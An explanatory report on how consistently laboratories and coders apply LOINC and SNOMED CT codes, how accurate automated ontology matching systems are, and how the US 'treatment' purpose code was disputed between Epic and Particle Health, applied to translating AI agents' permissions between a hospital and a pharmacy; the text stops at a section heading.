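Laboratories have their own names for their tests, such as "GGTP" or "Creatinine, blood". LOINC (Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes) supplies common codes so a hospital can tell which test an outside result came from. The Regenstrief Institute, a nonprofit research organization, created LOINC in 1994 and still maintains it. According to the institute's *LOINC® version 2.83 enhances global health data exchange* (2026), LOINC now has more than 112,000 concepts.

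Each code stands for a combination of up to six attributes. The LOINC website illustrates them with code 806-0, a manual count of white blood cells in spinal fluid:

| Attribute | What it states | Value for 806-0 |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The substance or thing measured | Leukocytes (white blood cells) |
| Property | The characteristic measured | Number concentration |
| Time | The moment or period covered | Point in time |
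| System | The specimen | Cerebrospinal fluid |
| Scale | The type of result | Quantitative |
| Method | How the laboratory made the measurement | Manual count |

A code includes the test method only if the method affects how a clinician should interpret the result. The same test may therefore fit two valid codes, one with a method and one without.

Laboratory staff have to find the right code for each local test. HL7's *LOINC – IVD Test Code (LIVD) Mapping* describes them using LOINC's definitions, a search tool and their own knowledge of the test and the device. The facts they need are often spread across different fields. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* gives the example of a test named only "glucose", with the specimen, unit and equipment recorded elsewhere, if at all.

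### One heart test with two codes

In *Analysis of laboratory data transmission between two healthcare institutions* (2024), Luu, Campbell and colleagues sent a simulated patient's results between the University of Nebraska Medical Center in Omaha and Children's Health in Dallas. Both hospitals run a high-sensitivity test for troponin I, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Nebraska coded the test as 89579-7, which specifies the high-sensitivity method. Dallas used 10839-9, the code for the standard test, which has the same name but without the method. A search for Nebraska's code would therefore miss the Dallas result.

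The numbers differed too. Luu and colleagues used results from a quality program in which many laboratories test portions of the same specimen. Laboratories with Nebraska's instrument averaged 14 pg/mL, and those with Dallas's instrument averaged 44.1. Each value is normal at its own hospital, since the upper limit is 21 in Nebraska and 45 in Dallas. But a Nebraska physician who judged the Dallas result by Nebraska's range would see a value more than twice the upper limit and might suspect a heart attack.

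Correct codes would not have solved this. Both hospitals correctly used the same code for D-dimer, a marker of blood clots, but one result was about 279 ng/mL and the Dallas result was 0.368 mcg/mL, which is about a third higher after conversion to the same unit. Utah's prescription renewals have a similar problem, because one agreed term covers different amounts of medical review.

The hospitals' codes differed for three of the six tests that Luu and colleagues compared in detail. Nebraska used a retired code for the diabetes test hemoglobin A1c and a whole-blood code for a clotting test done on plasma. The researchers chose these six tests because the results varied between instruments, so this share is not a general error rate.

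### How often laboratories choose different codes

In *Encoding laboratory testing data*, Cholan, Pappas and colleagues (2022) used a larger sample to compare the LOINC codes in use at five American medical centers with the codes the tests' manufacturers recommended. The codes differed for 136 of 331 tests (41%).

That figure overstates the problem in some ways. One center accounts for 108 of the 136 mismatches, and its data did not identify the exact model of each instrument. At the other four centers, 28 of 132 codes differed (21%), and one of these centers matched on all 29 of its tests. A mismatch also isn't necessarily the hospital's mistake. For blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, two centers used the same code, which was for mass per volume, while the manufacturer's code was for moles per volume. The study counts both as mismatches, even though the two hospitals would have understood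 each other's results. In other cases, the hospital chose a valid code that omitted the method.

Cholan and colleagues recruited centers with strong information technology, so ordinary laboratories may do worse. Even these centers' catalogs contained retired codes and entries that were not LOINC codes.

In an earlier survey, *A Survey of LOINC Code Selection Practices* (2020), the College of American Pathologists asked 1,916 laboratories in the United States and Canada which codes they used for ten common tests, and checked whether the codes were correct. Only 90 laboratories replied, and they may not be typical. Of the 275 codes they reported, 54 (19.6%) were wrong. Some were codes for the wrong specimen, and others were codes for a whole panel of tests, used to report a single result.

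Two of the wrong codes, 12345-1 and 5934-2, did not exist, and simple software could have caught both. According to the LOINC users' guide, the last digit of each code is a check digit calculated from the others, and both of these codes would have to end in 5 to be valid. The other 52 wrong codes were real codes for something else, so they would have passed this check.

Some older evidence is more favorable. *Correctness of Voluntary LOINC Mapping for Laboratory Tests in Three Large Institutions* (Lin, Vreeman and colleagues, around 2010) reported errors in 40 of the 884 tests reviewed, or less than 5%. One laboratory had coded "EPI CELL-UR", epithelial cells in urine, as the hormone epinephrine. But the reviewers could not verify the specimen for 562 of the tests, usually because the local name omitted it, so the true error rate may have been higher.

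Local names were often too vague to judge, so Lin and colleagues also looked at each test's units and typical results. "Red blood cells" might mean cells in blood at one laboratory and cells in spinal fluid at another, and the typical counts distinguish the two. This method would be useful for permissions too. A hospital could ask a pharmacy for a summary of what agents had done under "renew". If some renewals ended with a different drug, the hospital would learn that the pharmacy's "renew" includes substitution in practice, whatever its written definition.

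Valid codes can still be inconvenient if each organization picks a different one. *A distributed analysis approach for pharmacovigilance data from electronic medical records* describes a project across German university hospitals in which a test such as creatinine could have many LOINC codes, depending on the unit, specimen and method. The researchers had to check which codes each center supplied and adapt their code lists, or lose patients' results from the analysis.

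### Expert coders and SNOMED CT

Coding a diagnosis involves more judgment than coding a laboratory test. *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding* (Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues, 2023) reports the most favorable recent result. Two rheumatologists independently assigned SNOMED CT codes to diagnoses from an English hospital's outpatient letters. They presumably knew most of these diagnoses from their own practice. They chose exactly the same codes for 73% of the 130 diagnoses compared, and codes at most two links apart in SNOMED CT's hierarchy for 90%. A panel of clinicians judged 98% of their codes good or acceptable.

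Agreement was slightly lower in *Assessing the Terminological Representation of Context Factors in Clinical Decision-Making* (Schuler, Sedlmayr and Henke, 2026). Two medical informatics specialists looked for SNOMED CT concepts to match 189 factors that influence physicians' decisions, such as workload and patient preferences. They made the same choice for 130 factors (69%), and for 116 of these (61% of all factors) they also agreed on how closely the concept matched. They eventually found a concept for 70 of the 75 factors about patients. The factors about institutions, which include guidelines and scope of practice, are more like permissions, and the specialists found a concept for only 7 of those 14.

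Coders agreed much less often in a European project that tested SNOMED CT on short clinical texts. In *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT*, Miñarro-Giménez, Martínez-Costa and colleagues (2018) compared two coders' work on 231 phrases with a reference prepared by experts. The two coders chose the same codes for 67 phrases (29%), and 50 of those matched the reference. One error was coding "MVT qd", which meant a daily combination of three cancer drugs, as a daily multivitamin.

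Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to carelessness or a lack of medical knowledge. The coders were physicians or final-year medical students, and the project did not require experience with medical vocabularies. They also worked across many specialties and often had to combine several codes for one phrase. These differences probably explain much of the gap between their 29% and the rheumatologists' 73%.

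Professional coders have disagreed as well. For *Variation of SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts Among Coding Experts*, Andrews, Richesson and Krischer (2007) sent 319 items from rare-disease studies to three commercial coding companies and found no significant agreement, even by a very liberal definition. Different SNOMED CT codes can express the same meaning, so for a follow-up study, *Comparing Heterogeneous SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts*, Andrews, Patrick and colleagues (2008) used software to look for such equivalents, but the data still weren't acceptably comparable.

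For permissions, the rate of exact agreement matters more than the share of codes that clinicians found acceptable, which was 98%. "Renew or substitute" might be only one link above "renew, same drug" in a hierarchy, but the broader permission lets an agent change the patient's drug.

Two kinds of error can also occur when organizations classify the same act differently. Suppose the hospital and the pharmacy share a list containing "renew prescription" and "change medication". The hospital files the switch from atorvastatin to rosuvastatin under "change medication", and the pharmacy files it under "renew prescription". If the hospital gives its agent only "renew prescription", the pharmacy will again let it switch the drug. If the hospital gives another agent only "change medication", the pharmacy will refuse a switch the hospital meant to allow. Because both organizations believe they are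 using the same vocabulary, they have no crosswalk that would show them the difference.

### What raises agreement

There is only weak evidence that coders agree more often when they have fewer codes to choose from. Miñarro-Giménez, Cornet and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative analysis of manual annotation of clinical text samples*, compared SNOMED CT with other sets of vocabularies in six languages and found low agreement with all of them. Their data neither confirmed nor refuted that having fewer codes helps. LOINC's maintainers do recommend that laboratories with large catalogs start from a list of about 2,000 common tests, which at least shortens the search.

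Simpler items seem easier to code consistently. The rheumatologists' codes matched the panel's agreed answer 78% of the time overall, and 88% of the time when the text contained only one finding. A permission list might also benefit from separate entries for renewing a drug and replacing it.

Coders also agree more when software suggests a code, as Varghese, Sandmann and Dugas (2018) found with six medical experts in *Web-Based Information Infrastructure Increases the Interrater Reliability of Medical Coders*. But two people can accept the same wrong suggestion, and suggestions can hide how much people disagree on their own. In *Developing a SNOMED CT–Based Value Set to Document Symptoms and Diagnoses*, two people mapped 827 terms for adverse drug events and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, a high score for agreement corrected for chance. Both accepted all 522 matches that software had already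 made, so they must have disagreed on 139 of the other 305 terms, or nearly half.

The two mappers resolved all 139 disagreements by discussion, as Schuler and colleagues did with theirs. This kind of review works well, but someone has to compare both sets of choices. A hospital and a pharmacy that adopt a list separately never make that comparison. They could make it by each coding the same fifty sample acts with the shared terms and then discussing the differences.

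Laboratories take part in quality programs that send out specimens and compare the results. The College of American Pathologists' *In Vitro Diagnostic Encoded Test Result Data Validation and Quality Improvement* (2024), a report for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), applies a similar idea to codes, using simulated test submissions and error reports. A conformance test for agent permissions would need sample acts with known answers, because checking only that each term is on the list would miss errors like those 52 wrong LOINC codes.

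### What US rules achieved

Federal rules require LOINC codes for exchanging laboratory data, according to *Logical observation identifiers names and codes for laboratorians* (Stram, Gigliotti and colleagues, 2020). In 2017, the FDA announced that it would also require them for laboratory tests in new drug applications from March 2020. Before that deadline, CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, quoted Luu as saying that laboratories were struggling with the number of options and that the industry was not ready.

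The rules became more specific during the pandemic. The CARES Act of 2020 required laboratories to report COVID-19 test results to the federal government. The Department of Health and Human Services then ordered them to use a published table of codes for each manufacturer's test. Medicare's administrators added financial penalties for hospitals that failed to report required COVID-19 data.

The table may have helped. In Cholan and colleagues' breakdown by center, 11 of 14 COVID-19 tests matched the manufacturer's code, compared with 184 of 317 other tests. Their discussion gives 9 of 11 for COVID-19, and either sample is too small to establish whether the table helped. Staff at the centers said that the manufacturers' files reduced the guesswork. Cholan and colleagues conclude that supplying the files was not sufficient, but they did not require laboratories to consult the files before choosing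 codes. Their results are therefore better evidence about the effect of publishing a list than about how well it works when people use it.

Luu and colleagues explain that the main federal law on laboratory quality covers a report from the laboratory to its first destination, typically the hospital's own record system. It does not cover results that the hospital then sends to another hospital through an exchange platform. In their test, the receiving hospital's list of results consistently omitted the specimen. A similar rule for agents might require a permission code in every request without making anyone responsible for checking that the receiver understood it.

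### Keeping a shared list current

Around 2010, Lin and colleagues found that a urine test for benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, could fit a LOINC code with the method "screen", one with the method "confirm" or one with no method. Regenstrief's August 2026 version of LOINC added about 1,260 concepts for drug and toxicology tests and began discouraging older ones that describe a method only as "screen" or "confirm".

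LOINC codes are permanent, so a retired code stays in the database and old records remain readable. As of August 2023, 4,832 of LOINC's 101,632 terms were deprecated and 1,506 were discouraged (LOINC, 2023). Hospitals can easily keep using retired codes, as Nebraska did for hemoglobin A1c. *LOINC implementation approaches in academic medical research centers* found no uniform way of implementing LOINC at American research centers and no common measure of how complete or accurate a center's codes are.

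The status of a term can also be hard to share. SNOMED International's *Discouraged LOINC Concepts* explains that SNOMED CT marks each concept as either active or inactive, with no status for "discouraged". The version of LOINC that SNOMED International publishes with Regenstrief now records that status in a separate annotation. Permissions could use a similar status, so that issuers stop granting an ambiguous "renew" while receivers honor existing grants until they expire. If the pharmacy's software recognized only active and inactive terms, it would have to either reject agents with valid grants or keep accepting new grants of a term that issuers were supposed to stop using.

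## Automatic ontology matching: how it works and how often it is right

People wrote or checked most of the clinical mappings described so far, and that work is slow. A hospital that deals with two hundred pharmacies, each with its own permission list, would struggle to compare every list by hand. Computer scientists have tried for more than twenty years to automate such comparisons, which they call ontology matching. An ontology is a vocabulary with formal relations between its terms, such as "every kitchen is a room", that software can reason over.

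A matching system takes two ontologies and produces an alignment, which the International Workshop on Ontology Matching (2025) defines as a set of correspondences between related terms. In the form that Rovai (2026) uses in *From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub*, each entry has four parts:

(term in the first ontology, term in the second, relation, confidence)

An entry for the hospital and the pharmacy might be ("renew prescription", "refill medication", equivalent, 0.92). The number is the confidence, a score that the software calculates, not the probability that the entry is correct. The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has compared matching systems on common tests since 2004. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one of these tests, every entry to which Matcha, a leading system,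 assigned its highest confidence was wrong.

### How a matching system works

Most systems begin by comparing the names of terms. The simplest method matches two terms if they have the same label or share a synonym. Another method counts how many letters it would have to change to turn one label into the other, so it can match labels with slightly different spellings. Newer systems convert each label into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Labels with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so these systems can match "renew" with "refill" even though the words look different.

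Two organizations may use the same word for different things, so many systems also compare structure, meaning the broader and narrower terms around each candidate. If "renew" comes under "continue existing treatment" at the hospital and under "manage medications" at the pharmacy, the two permissions probably differ. Some systems make little use of this evidence. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues tested LogMap, a long-established matcher, on records that link drugs, genes and symptoms. When the records had labels, changing what they were linked to did not change LogMap's results.

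A matching system can look up terms in an outside dictionary or a third ontology to find connections that neither of the two ontologies being matched contains. According to OAEI's *Anatomy* (2026), simple comparison of names finds many of the pairs in its anatomy test, but others sometimes require medical knowledge. The results depend on how well the dictionary covers the subject. *AgentMap* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason LogMap's accuracy ranged from 0.470 to 0.901 across four tasks.

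These comparisons produce far too many candidates, so the system drops those with low confidence and often allows each term only one partner. In Rovai's *Open Ontologies* (2026), the one-partner rule raised the system's score on the anatomy test from 0.182 to 0.832 out of 1. A confidence threshold can also help, even when the confidence scores are unreliable. In the test where Matcha's most confident entries were wrong, a threshold of 0.9 cut its wrong entries from 222 to 46 without losing any correct ones.

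The one-partner rule suits anatomy, where a mouse's heart corresponds only to a human heart. It suits permissions less well, because the hospital's "renew" might correspond to two pharmacy permissions together, "repeat last supply" and "change manufacturer", and the rule would keep only one of them.

Some systems finish with logical repair. They look for contradictions among the remaining entries, and remove or weaken the entries that cause them.

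### Precision, recall and F-measure

Researchers score a system by comparing its entries with a reference alignment, an answer key that experts have usually written or checked. Precision is the share of the system's entries that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct entries that the system found.

Suppose the hospital's and pharmacy's lists have 20 true matches. System A proposes 16 matches, of which 12 are correct, so

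precision = 12/16 = 0.75

recall = 12/20 = 0.60

The F-measure combines the two numbers into their harmonic mean:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

System B proposes 25 matches, of which 15 are correct. Its precision is 0.60, its recall is 0.75, and its F-measure is 0.67, the same as System A's. But System B makes 10 wrong matches, compared with 4 for System A. A variant called F0.5 gives precision more weight, so System A scores higher on it, with 0.71 to System B's 0.63. OAEI reports this variant for some of its tests, but most of its rankings use the ordinary F-measure.

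### What the 2025 tests found

Twenty systems took part in OAEI's 2025 campaign. The anatomy test, which OAEI has used since 2007, asks for matches between 2,744 terms for mouse anatomy and 3,304 terms for human anatomy. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues report these results, among others:

| System | Entries | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matcha | 1,485 | 0.951 | 0.931 | 0.941 |
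| Agent-OM | 1,396 | 0.959 | 0.883 | 0.920 |
| LogMapLLM | 1,324 | 0.964 | 0.842 | 0.899 |
| LogMap | 1,402 | 0.917 | 0.848 | 0.881 |
| Identical names only | 946 | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.766 |

Matcha had the best F-measure, but about 73 of its entries were wrong. Accepting only identical names produced about three wrong entries and still found 62% of the matches. Anatomists evidently mean the same thing when they use the same name, but a name in permission lists can have more than one meaning, as "renew" does.

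Scores were lower on most of the larger biomedical vocabularies. Among systems without training examples, the best F-measure on each of five tasks ranged from 0.715 to 0.908. The best scores for matching SNOMED CT with the US National Cancer Institute's thesaurus were 0.760 on drugs and 0.782 on tumors.

Answer keys can also be disputed. In *Quality issues on mappings between ICD10 and SNOMED CT*, Reynares and Splendiani compared hand-built maps from OHDSI and SNOMED International on 1,747 ICD-10 codes that each map pairs with a single SNOMED CT concept. These should be the easy cases, but the maps disagreed on 481 of them (27.5%). A system that reproduced OHDSI's map perfectly would therefore score only 72.5% on these codes if SNOMED International's map were the answer key.

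In most OAEI tests, systems look only for equivalent terms. In a new track in 2025, they also had to identify broader, narrower and partly overlapping terms. The best average F-measure over the track's ten datasets was 0.193, and on five pairs of industrial product catalogs it was 0.091. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues suggest that the catalog scores are low because the catalogs have few equivalent categories. For one pair, GPC and UNSPSC, the answer key contains 255 equivalences and 17,738 partial overlaps, with the overlaps making up about 90% of all entries. If permission lists resemble these catalogs, a receiver that treats related permissions as the same will often grant some access it should refuse and, at the same time, refuse some it should grant.

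A complex correspondence links a term to a combination of terms. For example, "accepted paper" in one conference ontology may equal "paper with a decision of acceptance" in another. Permissions need such combinations too, because the hospital's "renew" might equal the pharmacy's "renew" without "substitute". Matcha was the only system to attempt the conference test in 2025, and none of its complex correspondences was correct. All of them included constructions that the required format does not allow, so the result partly reflects bad formatting. On three new biomedical datasets, Matcha scored between 0.465 and 0.554 on a more lenient measure that gives credit for partial resemblance.

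### What language models have added

Language models have made some existing matchers more precise. The figures in the table imply that LogMapLLM, which combines LogMap with a language model, made about 48 wrong entries on the anatomy test, compared with LogMap's 116, and about ten fewer correct ones. On all five biomedical tasks without training examples, its F-measure was higher than LogMap's, by between 0.015 and 0.046. LogMap-Bio, a version without a language model, scored higher than LogMapLLM on two of the five.

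Systems that rely more heavily on language models have had uneven results. Agent-OM, which Qiang, Wang and Taylor (2025) describe in *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025*, came second in anatomy in its first campaign, but its F-measure on the tumor terms was 0.211, compared with 0.736 for plain LogMap.

Finding the right broader term remains much harder than finding an equivalent. Song and colleagues tested AgentMap, a system that makes several calls to a language model, on both tasks together. It first retrieves the five target terms whose embeddings are most similar to the source term's and asks the model whether any is equivalent. If none is, the model looks for a broader term among the five, then among their parents, then their grandparents.

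To create questions with no equivalent answer, the researchers deleted the equivalent term from the target ontology and made its direct parent the correct answer. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the share of correct answers was:

| Subject | Equivalent term | Closest broader term |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts | 0.957 | 0.354 |
| Drugs | 0.981 | 0.378 |
| Diseases | 0.944 | 0.513 |
| Food | 0.753 | 0.174 |

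Much of the limited success came from the search through parent terms. Without it, accuracy on broader terms for body parts fell from 0.354 to 0.148. The best models of late 2026 are far stronger than GPT-4.1-mini and might do considerably better.

The scoring counts a term two levels up as wrong, even though it is truly broader. This strictness suits permissions, where a single step up can already grant too much. But every source term in the test has a correct answer, so the scores do not show how often the system would propose a match for a term that has none, a case that matters a great deal for permissions. AgentMap's final prompt requires the model to pick a candidate even after the search has failed. A receiver that fails closed would need "no match" as a possible answer.

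A method that does well on a public benchmark may do worse on new material. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) summarizes a 2024 experiment by Macilenti and colleagues, who applied a prompting method that had worked on OAEI's tests to a larger, unpublished alignment. The method lost most of its accuracy and failed on broader and narrower terms. They attributed the drop to those relations and the larger number of candidates. Models' training data may also have included public answer keys, which would inflate scores on old tests such as anatomy.

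### How two plausible mappings can imply something false

Suppose a matching system produces these two entries for the hospital and the pharmacy:

- "renew prescription" is equivalent to "update medication order"
- "change medication" is equivalent to "update medication order"

Each mapping looks reasonable by itself. Together they imply that "renew prescription" is equivalent to "change medication", although the hospital deliberately keeps the two apart. An agent with permission only to renew could then change the drug. Researchers call an alignment conservative if it adds no such new relations between terms within either original vocabulary.

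Mappings can also contradict each other. *Ontology alignment repair through modularization and confidence-based heuristics* (2013) calls an alignment coherent if it does not make any term impossible, and focuses on terms placed under two others that cannot share members.

Rovai gives an example from IES, a UK government standard for exchanging information, and BOT, an ontology for the layout of buildings. In IES, "Element" is a very general term that includes buildings. In BOT, an "Element" is a building component, buildings fall under "Zone", and nothing can be both. A matching system proposed that the two "Element" terms were equivalent, and that the two terms for a building were too. Every building would then be both an Element and a Zone in BOT's sense, so no building could exist in the combined ontology.

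Systems with high scores can still produce such contradictions. In OAEI's conference test, which has 21 pairs of ontologies, Matcha's alignments were incoherent for nine pairs and Agent-OM's for eight. LogMap, which checks for logical contradictions as it works, produced no incoherent alignments. Experts make these mistakes too. In *Improving Interoperability among Defence and National Security Ontologies* (2026), Dilworth, Cotovio and colleagues found that their own manually curated reference alignment made some terms logically impossible to satisfy.

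Repair software can delete one of the conflicting entries or weaken an entry from "equivalent" to "broader" or "narrower". Rovai used the second approach on 90 entries that linked IES to ten other ontologies, and the software weakened 56 of them. The entries had forced 526 new relations onto the original vocabularies before this step and forced none afterward. Human review alone left 73 new relations. But weakening did not fix the confusion over "Element", which a reviewer had to correct. Rovai's *Consistency Is Not Coherence* (2026) describes a related method that gives a counterexample for every relation it rejects. A hospital and a pharmacy could use these counterexamples to find where their definitions conflict.

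Checking vocabularies two at a time may not catch every wrong match. IES's building extension uses "Floor" for the structure people walk on, while Brick, an ontology for building equipment and sensors, uses it for a level of a building. A reviewer accepted the match between the two terms, and combining IES with Brick revealed no contradiction. The error appeared only when Rovai added BOT, which defines components and levels as separate kinds of thing. Five Brick terms, including "Basement" and "Rooftop", then became logically impossible. A hospital that checks its crosswalk with each pharmacy separately could miss similar conflicts.

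A coherent alignment can still be wrong. One of Rovai's alignments equates two terms called "event", although one means something that takes time and the other an instant. The software could not detect the error because neither ontology contained a statement that ruled out the match. Scope lists usually consist of names and short descriptions, with no formal statements about which permissions exclude each other, so logical repair can do little for them until somebody writes those statements.

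### Cross-references and chains of mappings

Many biomedical ontologies already contain cross-references, which link their terms to entries elsewhere. Laadhar, Abrahão and Jonquet (2020) examined about a million of these links from 30 open biomedical ontologies in *Investigating One Million XRefs in Thirty Ontologies from the OBO World*. By Reynares and Splendiani's account of that study, only 10.7% were mappings between ontologies, and cross-references are hard to reuse because ontologies use them ambiguously. Software that built a crosswalk by treating every cross-reference as an equivalence would therefore be wrong about nine times in ten.

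Even genuine mappings become less reliable in a chain. Suppose the hospital's permission passes through three mappings, first to a national list, then to a pharmacy chain's list, and finally to a mail-order partner's. If each mapping is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the probability that all three are right is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

So about 73% of permissions would arrive without an error. If each step had Matcha's precision on anatomy, 0.951, the figure would be 86%.

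If 10 permissions in 100 fail at each of the three steps, the number that get through all three ranges from 70, if different permissions fail each time, to 90, if the same 10 fail every time. Independent errors would leave about 73. The true figure is probably higher, because a vague term such as "manage account" is hard to map at every step.

Matching systems also share weaknesses. In OAEI's test on the circular economy (the reuse of materials), all four systems wrongly matched terms that had a word in common. Errors that fall on the same terms do less harm to a chain of matches than errors spread across different terms, but they make agreement between systems weaker evidence that a match is right. If three matchers all pair the hospital's "renew" with the pharmacy's, they may all have relied on the name.

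The 73% figure also doesn't measure how often the final permission is right. Two errors occasionally cancel out, and a correct mapping to a broader term can still widen a permission if the receiver ignores the label.

### Why an average score says little about permissions

Suppose a hospital has 100 permissions, each with one correct counterpart at the pharmacy. A cautious crosswalk maps 80 of them, all correctly, and leaves 20 unmapped. A complete crosswalk maps all 100, 98 of them correctly.

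| Crosswalk | Precision | Recall | F-measure | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Complete | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The complete crosswalk has the higher combined score on both measures, even the one that gives precision more weight. But if one of its two errors equates the hospital's "renew" with the pharmacy's broader "renew", every agent that can renew a prescription can also change the drug. The 20 gaps in the cautious crosswalk cause only refusals, which are easier to notice and undo, though not always harmless. The scores don't measure the consequences of errors, so they aren't enough to choose between the crosswalks.

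They leave out how often agents use each permission and what happens when a mapping is wrong. Using *I* for the acts the issuer's term covers and *R* for those the receiver's term covers, a more useful measure would add up, over all permissions,

uses × (harm from acts in *R* but not *I* + harm from acts in *I* but not *R*)

Two organizations would have to estimate these harms themselves, and the estimates would be rough. Even so, the "renew" error would rank as far more harmful than a mistaken match between two ways of viewing opening hours.

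Scoring matches more leniently can make the problem worse. OAEI's new track has a second measure that gives partial credit when one term's meaning includes the other's. This makes sense for searching product catalogs, where a shopper can ignore a few extra results. For permissions, it would give credit for matching "renew prescription" to "manage medications", the kind of match that grants too much access.

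A person could approve every high-risk mapping, but the share of approved mappings that are wrong can be higher than the reviewer's error rate. OAEI simulated reviewers who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. When LogMap was used to match anatomy terms, only 75% of the simulated reviewer's "yes" answers were correct, because most of the candidates the reviewer was shown were wrong. If 25 of 100 candidates are correct, such a reviewer approves 22.5 correct ones and 7.5 wrong ones on average. If a second reviewer with the same error rate must also approve each mapping, 20.25 correct ones and 0.75 wrong ones remain, so 96% of the approved mappings are correct. This calculation again assumes independent errors, but two pharmacists who both take "renew" to include substitution would approve the same wrong mapping.

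## The "treatment" code in US health record exchange

Besides diagnosis and laboratory codes, American health organizations exchange purpose-of-use codes, which indicate why a requester wants a patient's data, such as for treatment, payment or public health. Suppose a woman from Boston arrives unconscious at a hospital in Ohio. The Ohio hospital's software can request her records from a Boston hospital and mark the request "treatment". The Boston hospital's software can then send them within seconds, before anyone there has read the request.

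Of the codes used in health care, "treatment" is the closest to an agent's permission, because the receiver relies on it when deciding whether to act. A scope names the records that software may read, and a purpose code gives the reason for reading them. Under OAuth, the pharmacy's own server issues the token with the scope "renew", but a requester chooses its own purpose code. A valid signature confirms who sent the code but does not show that the stated purpose is true.

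### Why hospitals answer requests marked "treatment"

Much of this exchange runs through Carequality, a nonprofit framework of contracts, technical specifications and a shared directory that connects separate health networks. Carequality's *Statement Regarding Conclusion of Implementer Disputes* (2024) reports traffic of over one billion documents a month. Some companies sign Carequality's agreement directly, and their customers join through them. These companies include Epic, which sells medical record software to hospitals, and Particle Health, which retrieves records for other companies. The federal government endorses another framework, TEFCA (the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement), and Carequality plans to converge with it.

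HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, lets a hospital send records to another provider for treatment without the patient's written authorization. It also exempts these disclosures from its rule that organizations should share only the minimum necessary. Requests for payment or for "health care operations", such as quality reviews, do not get that exemption. Carequality generally requires its members to answer treatment requests but lets them decline most others. Answering an optional request means legal work and some privacy risk for a hospital, with little benefit, so many of these requests get no answer. A company that wants records therefore has a strong reason to label its requests as treatment.

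TEFCA splits "treatment" into two codes. Under procedures adopted in 2024, participants must answer requests that carry the "required treatment" code, which covers care involving a licensed clinician, but may decline requests that carry a more general treatment code. They must also answer patients who ask for their own records and have proved their identity. A vocabulary for agent permissions could make the same split. For example, every pharmacy in a network might have to honor "renew, same drug and dose" but could refuse a broader "renew".

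Both frameworks take their basic definition of treatment from HIPAA, and Carequality (2024) relies on it in its final resolution of a dispute between Epic and Particle. Under that definition, health care providers are giving treatment when they supply, coordinate or manage health care and related services, including when they consult each other or refer patients. Health care means any care, service or supply related to a person's health, including an assessment of their condition.

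This definition classifies activities, but the frameworks mostly check organizations. They vet a company when it joins, and the company's software then adds the code to each request. The same company could review records for both a patient's physician and a law firm under a single directory entry.

### The dispute between Epic and Particle Health

Epic filed its dispute in March 2024, accusing Particle of claiming a treatment purpose for three customers that were not providing treatment, and of hiding their identities behind its own gateway. Epic also complained that Particle and its customers had taken more than 7 million records from Epic's customers and shared only 100,000 in return. Particle denied misrepresenting its customers and filed a dispute of its own, alleging that Epic had stopped answering requests from several Particle customers without explanation, using arbitrary criteria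 that it did not disclose or apply to everyone.

A panel of three Carequality community members heard both disputes, with advice from two privacy experts and a technical expert. Carequality's steering committee adopted the panel's recommendations, and both companies accepted the result. The published version leaves out the customers' names.

One customer had offered its service as a way to screen people for possible legal claims. Epic supplied a video of a sales meeting in which this company retrieved the records of a prospective client who was not seeking treatment. The video did not show which network or purpose code the company had used, but the committee assumed from the context and the speed of the reply that it was a treatment request through Carequality. Particle watched the video, concluded that the company had misled it, and ended the contract. The company maintained that it had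 a valid patient authorization for every request.

This company looked less doubtful when it joined. Its lawyers had written a memorandum describing clinical reviews of patients' conditions by licensed providers, and the company mentioned a staff of physicians in the sales meeting. HIPAA defines health care broadly enough to make such a description plausible, even if most of the company's business is something else.

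Another customer confirmed that its requests were not for treatment. It said it obtained records for patients, with their signed authorization, so that the patients could discuss treatment options with their own physicians. Its chief executive had earlier assured Particle in writing that the company understood the treatment purpose and would use no other. Under HIPAA, unless the company is working for a provider, collecting records for such a discussion counts as helping patients get their own records, even though in ordinary speech it might well count as part of treatment.

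Carequality, which cannot impose fines, excluded both companies for 12 months and required them to get the committee's approval before rejoining. Particle also had to demand that both companies notify every provider that had sent them records, and that the company screening for legal claims delete the records it had received. The other company had already confirmed deleting its records.

The remaining customer was collecting records for a program run by another organization, called Organization A in the published resolution. Epic argued that these requests were for payment or health care operations. The privacy experts acknowledged that HIPAA does not count a health plan's own activities as treatment. But a health plan working under contract for a physician's practice can request records for treatment on the practice's behalf. The right code may therefore depend on a contract that the hospital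 receiving the request never sees.

The number of patients was also a problem. A federal commentary on HIPAA describes treatment as something done for "a single patient, not a population", whereas this customer had requested records for whole rosters of patients. It seems to have done so before their physicians had a real chance to opt out. The committee acknowledged that such requests are common and that the line between treatment and operations is unclear for them. It decided that the past requests may not have been for treatment, and that future ones could be if the program met these conditions:

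- Organization A has a signed contract with each practice.
- The practice chooses what triggers a request, such as an appointment.
- The practice can opt out.
- Only the few people at Organization A who work for the practices can see the underlying records.

The program had to stay paused until Particle obtained the paperwork. Others can check most of these conditions, which is clearly better than arguing over the word "treatment". A hospital and a pharmacy that disagreed about "renew" could settle it the same way, by listing what must be true of a renewal.

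The complaint about hidden identities also came from differing interpretations. Each request has one field for the organization that started it and another for the gateway that sent it. Particle originally put its customer in the first field and itself in the second, then put the customer in both at Epic's request. The technical expert found that the original arrangement followed the specifications, though they were slightly vague, and the committee told Epic to stop asking companies to change it. An agent's request would also need both fields. If a scheduling company sends a request on behalf of a hospital's agent, the pharmacy has to know that the authority comes from the hospital.

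### Epic's own test for treatment

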